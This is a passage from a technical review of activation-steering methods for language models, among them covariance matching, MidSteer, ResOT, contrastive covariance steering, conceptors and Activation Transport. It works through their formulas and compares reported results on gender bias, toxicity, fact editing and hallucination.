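The source point (4, 0) is two standard deviations from the source mean. The mean shift sends it to (6, 0), which is four standard deviations from the target mean. The full map leaves it at (4, 0), two standard deviations from the target mean. The mean shift sends (−4, 0) to (−2, 0), again four standard deviations from the target mean, and the full map sends it to (0, 0).

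The full map moved that last point twice as far as the mean shift did. Averaged over the whole source, the squared movement is 4 for the mean shift and 5 for the full map. Moving activations as little as possible therefore conflicts with placing them where target activations usually lie, and covariance matching moves them farther to place them better.

### Many maps match the same mean and covariance

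The covariance condition alone does not determine W. Every matrix of the form

W = Σ₁^(1/2) Q Σ₀^(−1/2)

meets it, where Q is any rotation or reflection. Reading from the right, Σ₀^(−1/2) whitens the source, turning it into a round cloud with the identity matrix as its covariance. Q turns this cloud, which stays round, and Σ₁^(1/2) recolours it, giving it the target's widths and tilt. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) describes several standard ways to whiten data and shows that they differ by such rotations.

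To find the map with the least movement, write the average squared displacement as

E‖d‖² = ‖m₁ − m₀‖² + tr Σ₀ + tr Σ₁ − 2 tr(WΣ₀),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q. It is largest, and the movement smallest, when W is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, and the MiMiC matrix is the one that satisfies this.

In the example, Q = I gives the MiMiC map, with an average squared movement of 5. Setting Q to a quarter turn anticlockwise raises this to 11 and sends (4, 0) to (2, 2). That point is also two standard deviations from the target mean, and the two maps cannot be distinguished by checking means and covariances. But the quarter turn moves what the first coordinate encoded into the second. If the first coordinate measured formality and the second measured topic, an unusually formal text would become a text of ordinary formality on an unusual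 topic.

The quarter turn shows that the mean and covariance constraints don't determine the map on their own, although *Representation Surgery* states in an appendix that they do, and that the least-movement objective is therefore irrelevant. The formula is still correct, but it depends on choosing to minimize movement, and therefore on the assumption that short moves preserve content.

### Gender and profession

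Singh and colleagues first tested the maps on a classification task. They represented short online biographies, each labelled with gender and one of 28 professions, by one activation vector per biography from the last layer of BERT, GPT-2 or Llama2-7B. They moved the activations of male biographies towards those of female ones, with a small neural network of 96.8% accuracy as the gate. They then trained a logistic regression on the edited activations to predict the profession.

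For each profession, they calculated the difference between the classifier's accuracy on men and on women in that profession. The gender gap in the table is the root mean square of these differences over all professions.

| Model | Edit | Gender gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 0.155 | 0.799 |
| | LEACE | 0.137 | 0.797 |
| | Mean | 0.141 | 0.797 |
| | Mean and covariance | 0.093 | 0.785 |
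| GPT-2 | None | 0.168 | 0.676 |
| | LEACE | 0.093 | 0.670 |
| | Mean | 0.094 | 0.670 |
| | Mean and covariance | 0.070 | 0.660 |
| Llama2-7B | None | 0.143 | 0.786 |
| | LEACE | 0.133 | 0.795 |
| | Mean | 0.139 | 0.797 |
| | Mean and covariance | 0.085 | 0.783 |

Covariance matching gave the smallest gap on all three models, and its accuracy was 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points below that of the unedited activations. A stronger mean shift might not do as well, because overshooting the target mean would separate the two sets again.

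LEACE and the mean shift gave similar results, as expected, since both equalize the means. They had little effect on BERT and Llama2, even though a linear classifier should no longer be able to use gender. This is because the gap compares men and women in the same profession, and equal means over all biographies do not imply equal means within each profession. Retraining the profession classifier can also weaken the effect. In an earlier test on BERT by Belrose and colleagues, LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the edited vectors raised it to 0.158.

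Covariance matching may help because a classifier's hit rate depends on both the mean and the spread of its scores. Suppose a classifier labels someone a nurse when their score is above 1. If the average score is 0 for both men and women, the group with more varied scores will cross the threshold more often. The experiment does not test this explanation.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether activations still cluster by gender. They proved that covariance matching makes the average squared distance between two activations of the same gender equal to that between activations of different genders. In the data, about 52% of an activation's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender after covariance matching, the level expected by chance. The mean shift was less effective. The theorem supports covariance matching less than it seems to, because when the means are equal, it requires only that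 the two sets have the same total variance, and a map that ignored every correlation could satisfy it.

### No advantage on dialect

A second classification experiment showed no such benefit. It used tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with positive and negative sentiment equally common. Singh and colleagues varied the share of the African-American English tweets that were positive from 50% to 95%, then trained a classifier to predict sentiment from Llama2-7B activations. As the imbalance grew, the gap between dialects rose from 0.064 to 0.193.

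The mean shift and covariance matching both moved the activations of Standard American English tweets towards those of African-American English ones. Averaged over the ten levels of imbalance, the gap was 0.034 with the mean shift and 0.042 with covariance matching. The mean shift had the smaller gap at seven levels, although most of the differences were small. At the highest imbalance, both maps reduced accuracy from 0.907 to 0.647. The unedited classifier became more accurate as the imbalance grew, which suggests that it was using dialect as a shortcut to sentiment, and both edits removed the shortcut.

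The two experiments show that a difference between the maps on one concept does not always hold for another. Because the experiments used different data and different concepts, we can't tell from them when covariance matters.

### Toxicity, and the missing comparison at equal effect

For text generation, Singh and colleagues fitted both maps on the last-token activations of comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. They applied the edits to the last layer of GPT-2 large at every generation step, but the gate allowed an edit only if the activation was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. The model wrote 25 short completions for each of 10,000 harmless-looking prompts, and Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored them.

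The toxicity probability, based on completions with a score above 0.5, fell from 0.25 to 0.16 with the mean shift and to 0.09 with covariance matching. The perplexity of the generated text, measured by the larger GPT-2 XL, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the mean shift and to 30.7 with covariance matching. Because covariance matching reduced toxicity more and also raised perplexity more, these results don't show which method raises perplexity less for the same reduction in toxicity.

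Perplexity rose nearly in proportion to the toxicity removed, by about 0.37 points per percentage point under the mean shift and 0.38 under covariance matching. One would expect this if covariance matching were simply a stronger edit. Varying the strength of the mean shift could settle whether it is, but Singh and colleagues did not do this.

An additional test, in which they removed the gate and edited every activation, gives a closer match:

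| Edit | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of generated text | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean, with gate | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Mean and covariance, with gate | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean, no gate | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| Mean and covariance, no gate | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

Gated covariance matching removes slightly more toxicity than the ungated mean shift and produces text with lower perplexity, but it raises perplexity on Wikipedia text slightly more. It also benefits from the gate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the matrix.

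Without the gate, covariance matching removed the most toxicity but more than doubled perplexity on Wikipedia text, while the mean shift raised perplexity by about one point. The matrix W is correct only for activations that resemble the source set, and the displacement (W − I)h + b can be very large for other activations. Knowing when to intervene therefore matters more for covariance matching than for the mean shift.

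Neither map was competitive with the best toxicity methods of the time. DExperts, which adjusts the output probabilities with two fine-tuned models, reached a toxicity probability of 0.02 at a perplexity of 27.2. Singh and colleagues suggest that their maps performed worse because they fitted them on the last token of whole comments but applied them at every generation step. However, the maps need no fine-tuning and no gradient calculations during generation.

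### What else changes in the text

The biography experiment by Avitan and colleagues tests faithfulness more directly. Covariance matching reliably changed the apparent gender in both directions. Annotators read 86% of the originally male biographies as female after the edit, compared with 10% before. The text remained fluent, with a perplexity of 18.3, compared with 18.2 when the same system encoded and rewrote biographies without an edit. But annotators found the female-to-male versions less readable than the originals.

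Other content changed along with gender. In male-to-female edits, "Ms" often replaced "Dr." before a doctor's name. Words such as "domestic" and "maternal" became more common, while "hardware" and "enterprise" became less common. One edit turned a Florida lawyer with no stated speciality into a woman who practised family law, among other fields. The imperfect conversion back to text causes some unrelated changes, but the frequency counts compare edited biographies with unedited ones that went through the same conversion.

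Male and female biographies in the data differ in profession and wording, and the map transfers those differences too. The edited text may resemble real examples from the target set without preserving the rest of the person's biography. When Avitan and colleagues strengthened the edit by shifting the activations further along the difference of means, the text contained more stereotyped details and its structure changed more.

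*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) tests whether an edit has side effects on unrelated text. Because language models choose tokens partly at random, two runs can differ even without steering. The method recovers random draws that would have produced the unedited text and reuses them in the edited model, so any difference comes from the edit. The test used 500 five-word openings from Wikipedia, with continuations of up to 25 tokens.

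One of the edits was a MiMiC map from male to female, fitted on 15,000 pairs of professors' biographies and applied to every token at layer 16 of GPT2-XL and Llama-3-8B. An ideal gender edit would leave most continuations unchanged. But in one sentence about a moth, the steered Llama changed the species' location from Sri Lanka to New Guinea, and in another sentence it changed the album a song came from. For comparison, weight edits that changed a single fact, such as the location of the Louvre, altered only about 10% to 15% of the unrelated text.

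Small changes in token choice accumulate as a model writes, so a different continuation is not necessarily worse. ITI also changed the same two sentences on Llama, so the problem is not specific to covariance matching. Because ITI steered towards truthfulness rather than targeting gender, the study does not show which kind of map causes more drift.

### Editing facts with the same map

*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) uses covariance matching to change individual facts and compares it with a mean shift built from the same data. To change the answer to a question, the method generates about 100 paraphrases of a prompt that leads to the old answer. The source set contains the model's last-layer activations at the final token of each paraphrase. The target set contains the same activations when the prompts follow an instruction that makes the model give the new answer. The method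 then fits the MiMiC formula to the two sets, with a regularization constant because the examples are too few to determine a full covariance matrix.

SAKE uses a separate map for each edited fact. When a new prompt arrives, SAKE measures the distance between its embedding and the centre of the prompts used for the edit. If the distance is below a threshold, SAKE applies the map; otherwise, it leaves the model unchanged. A higher threshold applies the map to more paraphrases, but also to more unrelated prompts.

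On 2,000 edits from Counterfact, a standard collection of false facts for testing such methods, the full map greatly outperformed the mean shift on paraphrases:

| Model | Edit | New answer on the original prompt | New answer on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Mean shift | 85.1% | 35.5% |
| | SAKE | 97.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2-7B | Mean shift | 91.1% | 40.7% |
| | SAKE | 97.7% | 82.0% |

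Using many prompts accounts for little of this gain. ActAdd, which takes its vector from one pair of prompts, scored 29.8% on paraphrases for GPT2-XL and 33.7% for Llama. Averaging over many prompts added about 6 or 7 points, and replacing the mean shift with the full map added another 41 to 49. The full map probably does better because the instruction makes the target activations cluster tightly around the new answer. The map can then shrink the differences between paraphrases, which a mean shift preserves. A stronger mean shift might close part of the gap, but the experiment tested only the plain difference of means.

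The advantage was smaller and less consistent on questions whose answers depend on the edited fact. For example, if an edit changes who is president, the answer to a question about the president's son should also change. On one type of two-step question, the full map raised the score from 20.8% to 44.3% on Llama, but only from 47.9% to 50.0% on GPT2-XL.

Scialanga and colleagues do not compare SAKE with this mean shift on unrelated facts, arguing that the distance threshold largely determines the result. They do compare it with ActAdd, which used the same kind of threshold. On Counterfact questions about other subjects, SAKE preserved the original behaviour in 84.5% of cases on GPT2-XL and 85.6% on Llama, compared with 82.8% and 81.5% for ActAdd. ROME, which edits the model's weights, scored 82.7% and 93.5%.

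Questions about a different property of the same subject are harder because they are worded more like the edited fact. On these questions, SAKE scored 58.4% on GPT2-XL, compared with 50.7% for ActAdd. On Llama, ActAdd scored higher, at 59.4% compared with 56.9% for SAKE.

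## Affine maps that protect other concepts or use few dimensions

SAKE needed a regularization constant because a hundred paraphrases are too few to determine a full covariance matrix. The covariance matrix for a layer with 2,304 coordinates has 2,655,360 distinct entries, and most steering sets, with a few dozen to a few thousand texts, are also too small to determine them.

A covariance matrix estimated from n texts has nonzero variance in at most n − 1 directions. With 700 texts, at least 1,605 of the 2,304 directions have an estimated variance of zero. The full Gaussian map divides by the source's standard deviation in every direction, so it is undefined here.

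Variance estimates improve only slowly as we collect more texts. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and we have 9,216 independent texts, four per coordinate. The estimated variances still range from about 0.25 to 2.25. Whitening with this estimate would double the spread along the directions with the lowest estimates, even though their true variance is already 1.

### Shrinkage and projection

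Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance with a round cloud of the same total variance. In the standard form, which *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) applies to language-model activations,

Σ_ρ = (1 − ρ)Σ + ρ(tr Σ / d)I,

where d is the number of coordinates and ρ lies between 0 and 1. If the average variance is 2 and ρ is 0.05, an estimated variance of 0 becomes 0.1 and one of 10 becomes 9.6. The inverse now exists, and no direction is stretched without limit.

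However, shrinkage biases the estimate somewhat towards a round cloud. It also leaves the eigenvectors, the axes of the estimated cloud, unchanged, as *Covariance Shrinkage via Stochastic Interpolation* (2026) points out. If sampling noise has tilted the cloud the wrong way, shrinkage reduces the effect of the tilt but doesn't correct it.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) gives an idea of how much this matters, using a detector of harmful requests that inverts a covariance matrix of Llama-8B activations. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 61.3 with the raw inverse and 86.3 with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which sets ρ from the data. Ignoring every correlation gave 85.2, so nearly all of the gain came from avoiding a bad inverse. Steering is a different task, but the result is a reason to take per-coordinate maps seriously as another way to avoid the problem.

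Projection reduces the number of entries instead. Choose k perpendicular directions of length 1, put them in the columns of a matrix U, and describe each activation by the k numbers z = Uᵀh. After fitting a map T to these short vectors, the edit is

h′ = h + U(T(z) − z).

The map leaves the part of each activation perpendicular to the k directions unchanged. With k = 32, the covariance has only 528 distinct entries, and a few thousand texts are enough to estimate them well. The hard part is then choosing the directions, because the map cannot correct a difference that lies outside them.

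### Replacing one concept with another

*MidSteer* avoids the problem by estimating the large matrix, the covariance Σ of all activations, from general text. Σ doesn't depend on the concept, so it needs computing only once per model. The study used 50,000 prompts for it, though on Llama-2-7B the results hardly changed beyond about 5,000. Each concept needs only one vector, which the study estimated from 1,000 prompts.

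That vector is the covariance between the activation and a label. Let Z₁ be 1 for texts about the source concept and 0 otherwise, and let Z₂ do the same for the target concept. Let c₁ and c₂ be the covariances of h with Z₁ and Z₂. Each points from the overall mean m towards the mean activation of its concept, with a length that also depends on how common the concept is. MidSteer looks for the affine map that minimizes E‖h′ − h‖² subject to

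Cov(h′, Z₁) = c₂.

In other words, the edited activations must vary with the source label as the original ones varied with the target label. For one pair of concepts and an invertible Σ, the solution simplifies to

h′ = h + s(h)(c₂ − c₁), where s(h) = c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁).

The score s(h) measures how strongly an activation expresses the source concept compared with the average. The constraint requires a linear score whose covariance with Z₁ is 1, and s(h) has the smallest variance of all such scores, so it moves activations the least. Setting c₂ = 0 gives LEACE, which removes the concept, and setting c₂ = −c₁ gives LEACE-Switch, which reverses it.

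Every activation moves along the direction c₂ − c₁, except those with an average source score, which don't move. The overall mean stays the same. If the two concepts are equally common, the source concept's activations end up with the target concept's mean, as they would after a mean shift. But MidSteer isn't designed to match the target's variances and correlations.

The protection of other concepts has a limit that follows from the formula. If c₃ is the covariance of h with some third label, the edit changes it by

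(c₂ − c₁) · (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₃) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁).

This is zero only when c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₃ is zero, that is, when the source score does not vary with the third label. Editing the concept of dogs should therefore not affect legislators but may affect wolves. Minimizing average movement tends to keep side effects small, but it does not rule out any particular one.

For example, suppose the activations have mean zero and identity covariance, with c₁ = (1, 0) for horses and c₂ = (0, 1) for motorcycles. MidSteer sends (3, 0) to (0, 3) and leaves (0, 5) unchanged. A reflection that swaps the two coordinates also sends (3, 0) to (0, 3), but it sends (0, 5) to (5, 0), turning motorcycles into horses.

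### What MidSteer changes in text and images

The study compares MidSteer with LEACE-Switch and with a reflection along the difference of means, which it calls vanilla steering. Vanilla steering moves each activation in proportion to its component along that difference, so the study doesn't test MidSteer against adding a fixed vector.

One test replaced the concept of dogs with that of cats in Llama-2-7B-chat. The model answered 80 template prompts about each animal, with ten answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded each answer's relevance to a given concept from 0 to 10. The steering strength multiplies the displacement. A strength of 2 produces a full swap for the reflection and LEACE-Switch, and a strength of 1 produces a full replacement for MidSteer.

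| Edit | Strength | Dog score, dog prompts | Cat score, dog prompts | Cat score, cat prompts | Wolf score, wolf prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.7 | 0.2 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Reflection | 3 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| LEACE-Switch | 3 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| MidSteer | 1 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| MidSteer | 2 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| MidSteer | 3 | 0.7 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| MidSteer | 5 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 6.3 |

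At strength 2, MidSteer had a larger effect than either alternative did at any strength up to 5, and it left cats and wolves almost unchanged. This is a convincing advantage for replacing a concept in one direction. However, strength 1, where the map exactly meets its constraint and is optimal in theory, had almost no effect on the text, so the useful strengths are higher than the theoretical optimum.

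The side effects at high strength occur where the formula predicts. At strength 5, the average cat score was 3.9 for answers about wolves, 2.0 for those about pigs and cows, and 0.3 for those about legislators. The study's other judge, Llama-3.1-8B, found worse leakage, with a wolf score of 4.6 and a cat score of 5.8 on the wolf prompts. Replacing chihuahuas with muffins at strength 5 lowered the dog score on dog prompts from 9.7 to 3.7.

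MidSteer's results on toxicity were mixed. When it replaced toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, the toxicity score on hostile prompts fell from 0.371 to 0.281 at strength 5. Helpfulness stayed at 0.117, and relevance to four unrelated concepts stayed at about 8.5 out of 10. LEACE-Switch lowered toxicity to 0.346 at the same strength, and the reflection did not reduce it at all. On Qwen2.5-14B, MidSteer lowered toxicity only from 0.265 to 0.256 at strength 5, while the reflection lowered it to 0.239 and LEACE-Switch to 0.244. At strengths 1 to 3, MidSteer raised toxicity slightly.

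The study also used MMLU questions, but it measured how similar the edited model's answers were to the unedited model's, not whether they were correct. The similarity was 0.94 for MidSteer on Llama at strength 5. This suggests that the edit disturbed the model only mildly, but the score can't be compared with other methods' accuracy figures.

The benefit of a one-way map is clearest in image generation. When the study turned horses into motorcycles in the image model SDXL, all three edits worked about equally well at their default strengths, but they differed in how much they changed images from prompts that already asked for a motorcycle. Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far a set of images has changed, using the means and covariances of their features. For the motorcycle images, FID was 12.7 with MidSteer, 207.6 with LEACE-Switch and 212.4 with the reflection. For images of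 cows, it was 23.9, 25.2 and 42.7, respectively.

A second image test replaced violence with peace. At strength 5, MidSteer had the lowest violence score (6.0, compared with 20.8 for the reflection) but also the highest FID (134.6, compared with 122.2). At strength 3, its violence score was 12.5, still below the reflection's at strength 5, and its FID was 101.5. Its higher FID at strength 5 therefore came from steering harder.

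### Gaussian transport in a small subspace

*From Suppression to Repair* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ResOT, which, unlike MidSteer, matches the target's covariance, but only in a few dimensions. ResOT is for vision-language models, which answer questions about images and sometimes describe objects that are not there, errors known as object hallucinations.

The source and target sets come from 5,000 images, each with a faithful caption and a hallucinated one that mentions absent objects. For each image and caption, ResOT takes the activation at the last text position. It finds the leading directions of the hallucinated set, removes their components along the leading directions of the faithful set, and keeps the k strongest directions that remain. The edit is confined to the subspace these k directions span, which is perpendicular to the leading directions of the faithful set,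 so it can't change the faithful activations along those directions.

Inside this subspace, ResOT estimates both means and covariances with a shrinkage of ρ = 0.05 and fits the full Gaussian map T. The edit during generation is

h′ = h + λ g(h) U(T(z) − z),

with λ between 0 and 1. The gate g(h) compares how likely z is under the two fitted Gaussians. It is near 1 when z looks hallucinated, near 0 when it looks faithful and 0.5 when both are equally likely. ResOT also caps unusually large corrections. It edits 16 layers, and k is at most 128.

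Hallucination fell on all three models tested, all of which have a 7-billion-parameter language component. The table shows the share of captions that mention at least one absent object and the accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present.

| Model | Captions with absent objects, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.4% | 29.2% | 84.2% | 86.1% |
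| mPLUG-Owl2 | 56.8% | 30.2% | 78.2% | 82.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.2% | 39.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

A model could achieve the first result by saying less. There is slight evidence of this on LLaVA-1.5, where GPT-4o's rating of detail fell from 6.09 to 5.81 out of 10. However, its rating of accuracy rose from 5.72 to 6.77. On a separate benchmark, the share of real objects that the descriptions covered fell by 0.5 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 1.4 on mPLUG-Owl2, but rose by 0.1 on InstructBLIP.

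ResOT preserved general ability. On four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading text in images, it scored higher than the unedited model in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in one, and scored about 0.2 points lower in each of the other two. On MM-Vet, which tests several skills together, scores rose by 0.2 to 1.9 points. With ResOT, LLaVA-1.5 generated text at 81% of its normal speed.

Zhao and colleagues also compared a mean shift with the full Gaussian map in the same subspace. This comparison isolates the effect of the covariance better than most steering experiments do. In the table, BLEU-1 measures word overlap with reference captions, and MME tests perception and reasoning. Unedited LLaVA-1.5 mentions absent objects in 51.4% of captions and has a BLEU-1 of 0.174.

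| Edit on LLaVA-1.5 | Captions with absent objects | BLEU-1 | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian map, random subspace | 51.6% | 0.175 | 1787 |
| Removing the subspace | 37.8% | 0.190 | 1785 |
| Mean shift, no gate | 32.0% | 0.214 | 1798 |
| Gaussian map, no gate | 29.2% | 0.227 | 1814 |
| Gaussian map with gate | 29.2% | 0.233 | 1819 |

The mean shift alone achieved 87% of the Gaussian map's reduction in hallucination. Also matching the covariance reduced hallucination by another 2.8 percentage points (14 of 500 captions) and improved the other two scores. The choice of subspace mattered far more, since the same Gaussian map had no effect in a random subspace.

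Even the small gain from covariance may be partly due to edit strength. In a sweep of λ for the full method, stronger edits generally reduced hallucination and raised BLEU-1, and MME peaked at λ = 0.8. If the mean shift behaves similarly, a stronger shift could narrow the gap. The ablation has only one result for each edit, so it doesn't test this.

### Using covariance to clean a fixed vector

Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), by Xenos and colleagues, uses covariances to select which parts of a fixed vector to keep, then adds the resulting vector to every token in the usual way.

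CCS needs examples of several concepts. It averages their means to get a grand mean m_G, and for each concept c it computes the scatter

S_c = Σ_c + (m_c − m_G)(m_c − m_G)ᵀ,

which combines the spread within the concept with its distance from the grand mean. For a target concept t, it forms

A = S_t − r · (average of S_c over the other concepts),

where r sets how heavily to penalize variation found elsewhere. The k leading eigenvectors of A are directions along which the target's examples vary more than the others do. CCS projects m_t − m_G onto these directions and uses the result as the steering vector. If texts of every kind differ in topic, for instance, the topic direction has a large scatter in all of them, and the subtraction cancels it.

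For example, in the test with unbalanced topics described earlier, the unfiltered vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, while the CCS vector had only 0.07. The unfiltered vector's AxBench score fell to 0.306 out of 2, while CCS scored 0.543. Explicitly removing the topic direction, which requires knowing the topics, scored 0.583.

CCS outperformed the difference of means on all four benchmarks and all three models. The results for Gemma-2-9B are typical and also cover a per-coordinate transport map fitted across several layers. AxBench scores range from 0 to 2, and the others from 0 to 100.

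| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Per-coordinate transport | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| CCS | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

CCS also did better in long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, from 36% to 10% with the difference of means, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt.

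Part of this advantage comes from extra data, because CCS also learns from examples of other concepts. Adding five to ten of these concepts to a single neutral set improved its AxBench score markedly. Tuning k and r for each concept also helped. With both fixed, CCS's AxBench scores were 0.14 to 0.19 lower, though it still beat every other steering method in 10 of 12 cases. The projection itself helps too, since applying it to the ordinary difference of means added 0.28 to 0.36 points on AxBench.

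Like the trained vectors, CCS is a stronger fixed-vector baseline to compare transport methods against than the raw difference of means. It never inverts a covariance matrix, so near-zero variances do little harm, but Xenos and colleagues warn that scatter estimates from very small sets are still unreliable.

### Conceptors

A conceptor multiplies the activation by a matrix that keeps the directions in which a set of examples is strong and weakens the rest. Herbert Jaeger developed the idea for recurrent neural networks. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, applied it to language models. With R as the average of hhᵀ over the examples,

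C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹, and h′ = βCh,

where β sets the overall scale and the aperture a sets how selective the matrix is. If R has eigenvalue s in some direction, C multiplies that component by s/(s + a⁻²). With a = 10, the factor is 0.99 for s = 1, 0.5 for s = 0.01 and 0.01 for s = 0.0001. The term a⁻²I guarantees an inverse, so the formula works with few examples.

R is computed like a covariance matrix, but without subtracting the mean. A conceptor isn't designed to move a source distribution onto a target one. It only rescales an activation's existing component along each eigenvector of R, so it can't add a component that is missing.

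Postmus and Abreu tested conceptors on simple word tasks with GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. They compared conceptors with adding the mean activation of prompts that demonstrate the task, and with adding a mean-centred version, which first subtracts a general average and so is closer to a difference of means. For each method they report the best result over all layers and settings. Accuracy on antonyms was 20.5% with the plain mean, 31.2% with the centred mean and 52.1% with a conceptor. Accuracy on naming a country's capital was 32.0%, 63.9% and 81.6% respectively. The experiment did not measure damage to other abilities.

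Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, tested conceptors on open-ended text with two Gemma-2 models. They fitted each conceptor to 100 pairs of sentences from opposite ends of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment, pooling both ends. Their score is the share of prompts on which a classifier rates the steered answer higher than the unsteered one, so 0.5 means no net effect. On 500 new prompts, conceptors scored 0.68 and 0.72 for sentiment on the smaller and larger model, while the best additive method scored 0.56 and 0.61. For political leaning and depression, conceptors scored between 0.53 and 0.60 and led by 0.02 to 0.09.

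One additive method added the mean activation of all the training sentences. The other subtracted the mean of random sentences from the mean of both ends together, so its vector did not point towards either end. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues chose this to match the pooled conceptor. Because neither method used the usual difference of means, the comparison does not show whether conceptors beat a vector from negative to positive sentiment.

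The claim of greater stability also depends on which versions one compares. A setting counted as degenerate if it more than doubled the average length of the output, usually through repetition. This happened in 13% of settings when interpolating between h and Ch, and in 38% when replacing h with a multiple of Ch. The rates for the two additive methods were 30% and 58%. Interpolation had the lowest rate but was the weaker form of conceptor steering, with a median sentiment score of 0.40 compared with 0.52 for replacement. These rates cover whole grids of settings, so they don't compare the methods' side effects at an equal effect on sentiment.

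The number of examples may also limit what these conceptors represent. Two hundred sentences can span at most 200 of the 2,304 directions in Gemma-2-2B, and C removes the remaining directions, which number more than 2,000. At an aperture of 10, the conceptors for all three concepts had an effective dimension of about 196 to 198, so they kept nearly everything the training sentences spanned, whether or not it related to the concept.

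## Activation Transport: moving each coordinate separately

Another way to cope with too few examples is to ignore correlations. Activation Transport (AcT), which Rodríguez and colleagues developed at Apple, fits a separate straight-line map to each coordinate. A layer of Gemma2-2B has 2,304 coordinates, so AcT fits 4,608 numbers, a slope and an intercept for each coordinate, while covariance matching has to fit millions.

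The main version, Linear-AcT, is an affine edit with a diagonal matrix:

h′ⱼ = wⱼhⱼ + bⱼ.

A simpler version, Mean-AcT, fixes every slope wⱼ at 1, so it only shifts the activations. The two versions are otherwise the same, and comparing them shows what rescaling adds to a mean shift.

### Fitting a line to sorted values

AcT runs n source texts and n target texts through the model and averages each text's activations over its tokens. On Gemma2-2B, averaging preserved MMLU accuracy better than taking each coordinate's maximum or minimum over the tokens, which lowered accuracy to 47.0% and 45.9%, respectively.

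Each coordinate now has n source values and n target values. One-dimensional optimal transport pairs them in sorted order, x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ with y₁ ≤ … ≤ yₙ. Storing an exact quantile map for every coordinate would take too much memory, so Linear-AcT fits a line to the pairs by minimizing

Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ − b)².

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = m₁ − wm₀. With centred values x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − m₀ and ỹᵢ = yᵢ − m₁, the sum becomes Σ (ỹᵢ − wx̃ᵢ)². Its derivative with respect to w is zero when Σ x̃ᵢ(ỹᵢ − wx̃ᵢ) = 0, so

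w = Σ x̃ᵢỹᵢ / Σ x̃ᵢ².

The preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues has a misprint in the slope's denominator, which uses the target values, Σ ỹᵢ², where the ICLR version uses the source values. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) also gives the slope as a covariance divided by the source variance.

The misprint greatly changes the result for the earlier source values 1, 2, 3 and target values 2, 4, 9. The centred values are −1, 0, 1 and −3, −1, 4, so the correct slope is 7/2 = 3.5 and the intercept is −2. This line sends the source values to 1.5, 5 and 8.5, close to the target values. The misprinted formula gives a slope of 7/26, or about 0.27, and sends them to 4.73, 5 and 5.27, which are closer together than the source values even though the target values are farther apart.

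The least-squares slope equals r σ₁/σ₀, where r is the correlation between the two sorted lists (0.97 in the example). Since both lists increase, r cannot be negative, so the line never reverses the order of the values. The moved values have a standard deviation of rσ₁, slightly less than the target's, and the match is exact only if the two distributions have the same shape. Rodríguez and colleagues found that most activation coordinates have a single peak, so a line is a reasonable choice, but a coordinate with two clusters would need a curved map.

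Averaging over tokens creates a different problem. The slope measures how much harmless texts vary relative to toxic ones, but the edit applies to single tokens. If harmless texts vary more, the slope is above 1 and the edit also stretches the differences between tokens within a text, even if those were already right.

### Leaving values outside the observed range alone

A line fitted to a few hundred values is least reliable at the ends, and if its slope is above 1, it pushes extreme values further out. When AcT is used to reduce an unwanted behaviour, it therefore edits a coordinate only if its value lies between the smallest and largest source values, a range that Rodríguez and colleagues call the transport support. When used to induce a concept, it edits every value.

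They tested how well different ranges reduced toxicity in Gemma2-2B, from the middle 20% of the source values to the whole number line. For Linear-AcT, the full observed range reduced toxicity the most among the ranges that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1 point. Using the whole number line raised perplexity further.

The support is narrower than the range of token values because its ends come from text averages. If a coordinate is normally distributed and varies only from token to token, with 50 independent tokens per text, the text averages have about one-seventh the spread of the token values. The range of several hundred averages then covers only about a third of the tokens. Real texts also differ from one another, so the true share should be higher. The edit can also reverse the order of two values near an end of the range, because it moves a value just inside but not one just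 outside.

With this limit, Mean-AcT is no longer quite fixed-vector steering, because the coordinates it edits can vary from token to token. Whenever it edits a given coordinate, it adds the same amount.

### Fitting later layers after earlier edits

AcT usually edits many layers, and an edit at one layer changes the next layer's input. The method therefore fits the maps one layer at a time, in order. After fitting a layer's maps, it applies them, runs the texts again and fits the next edited layer's maps to the new activations.

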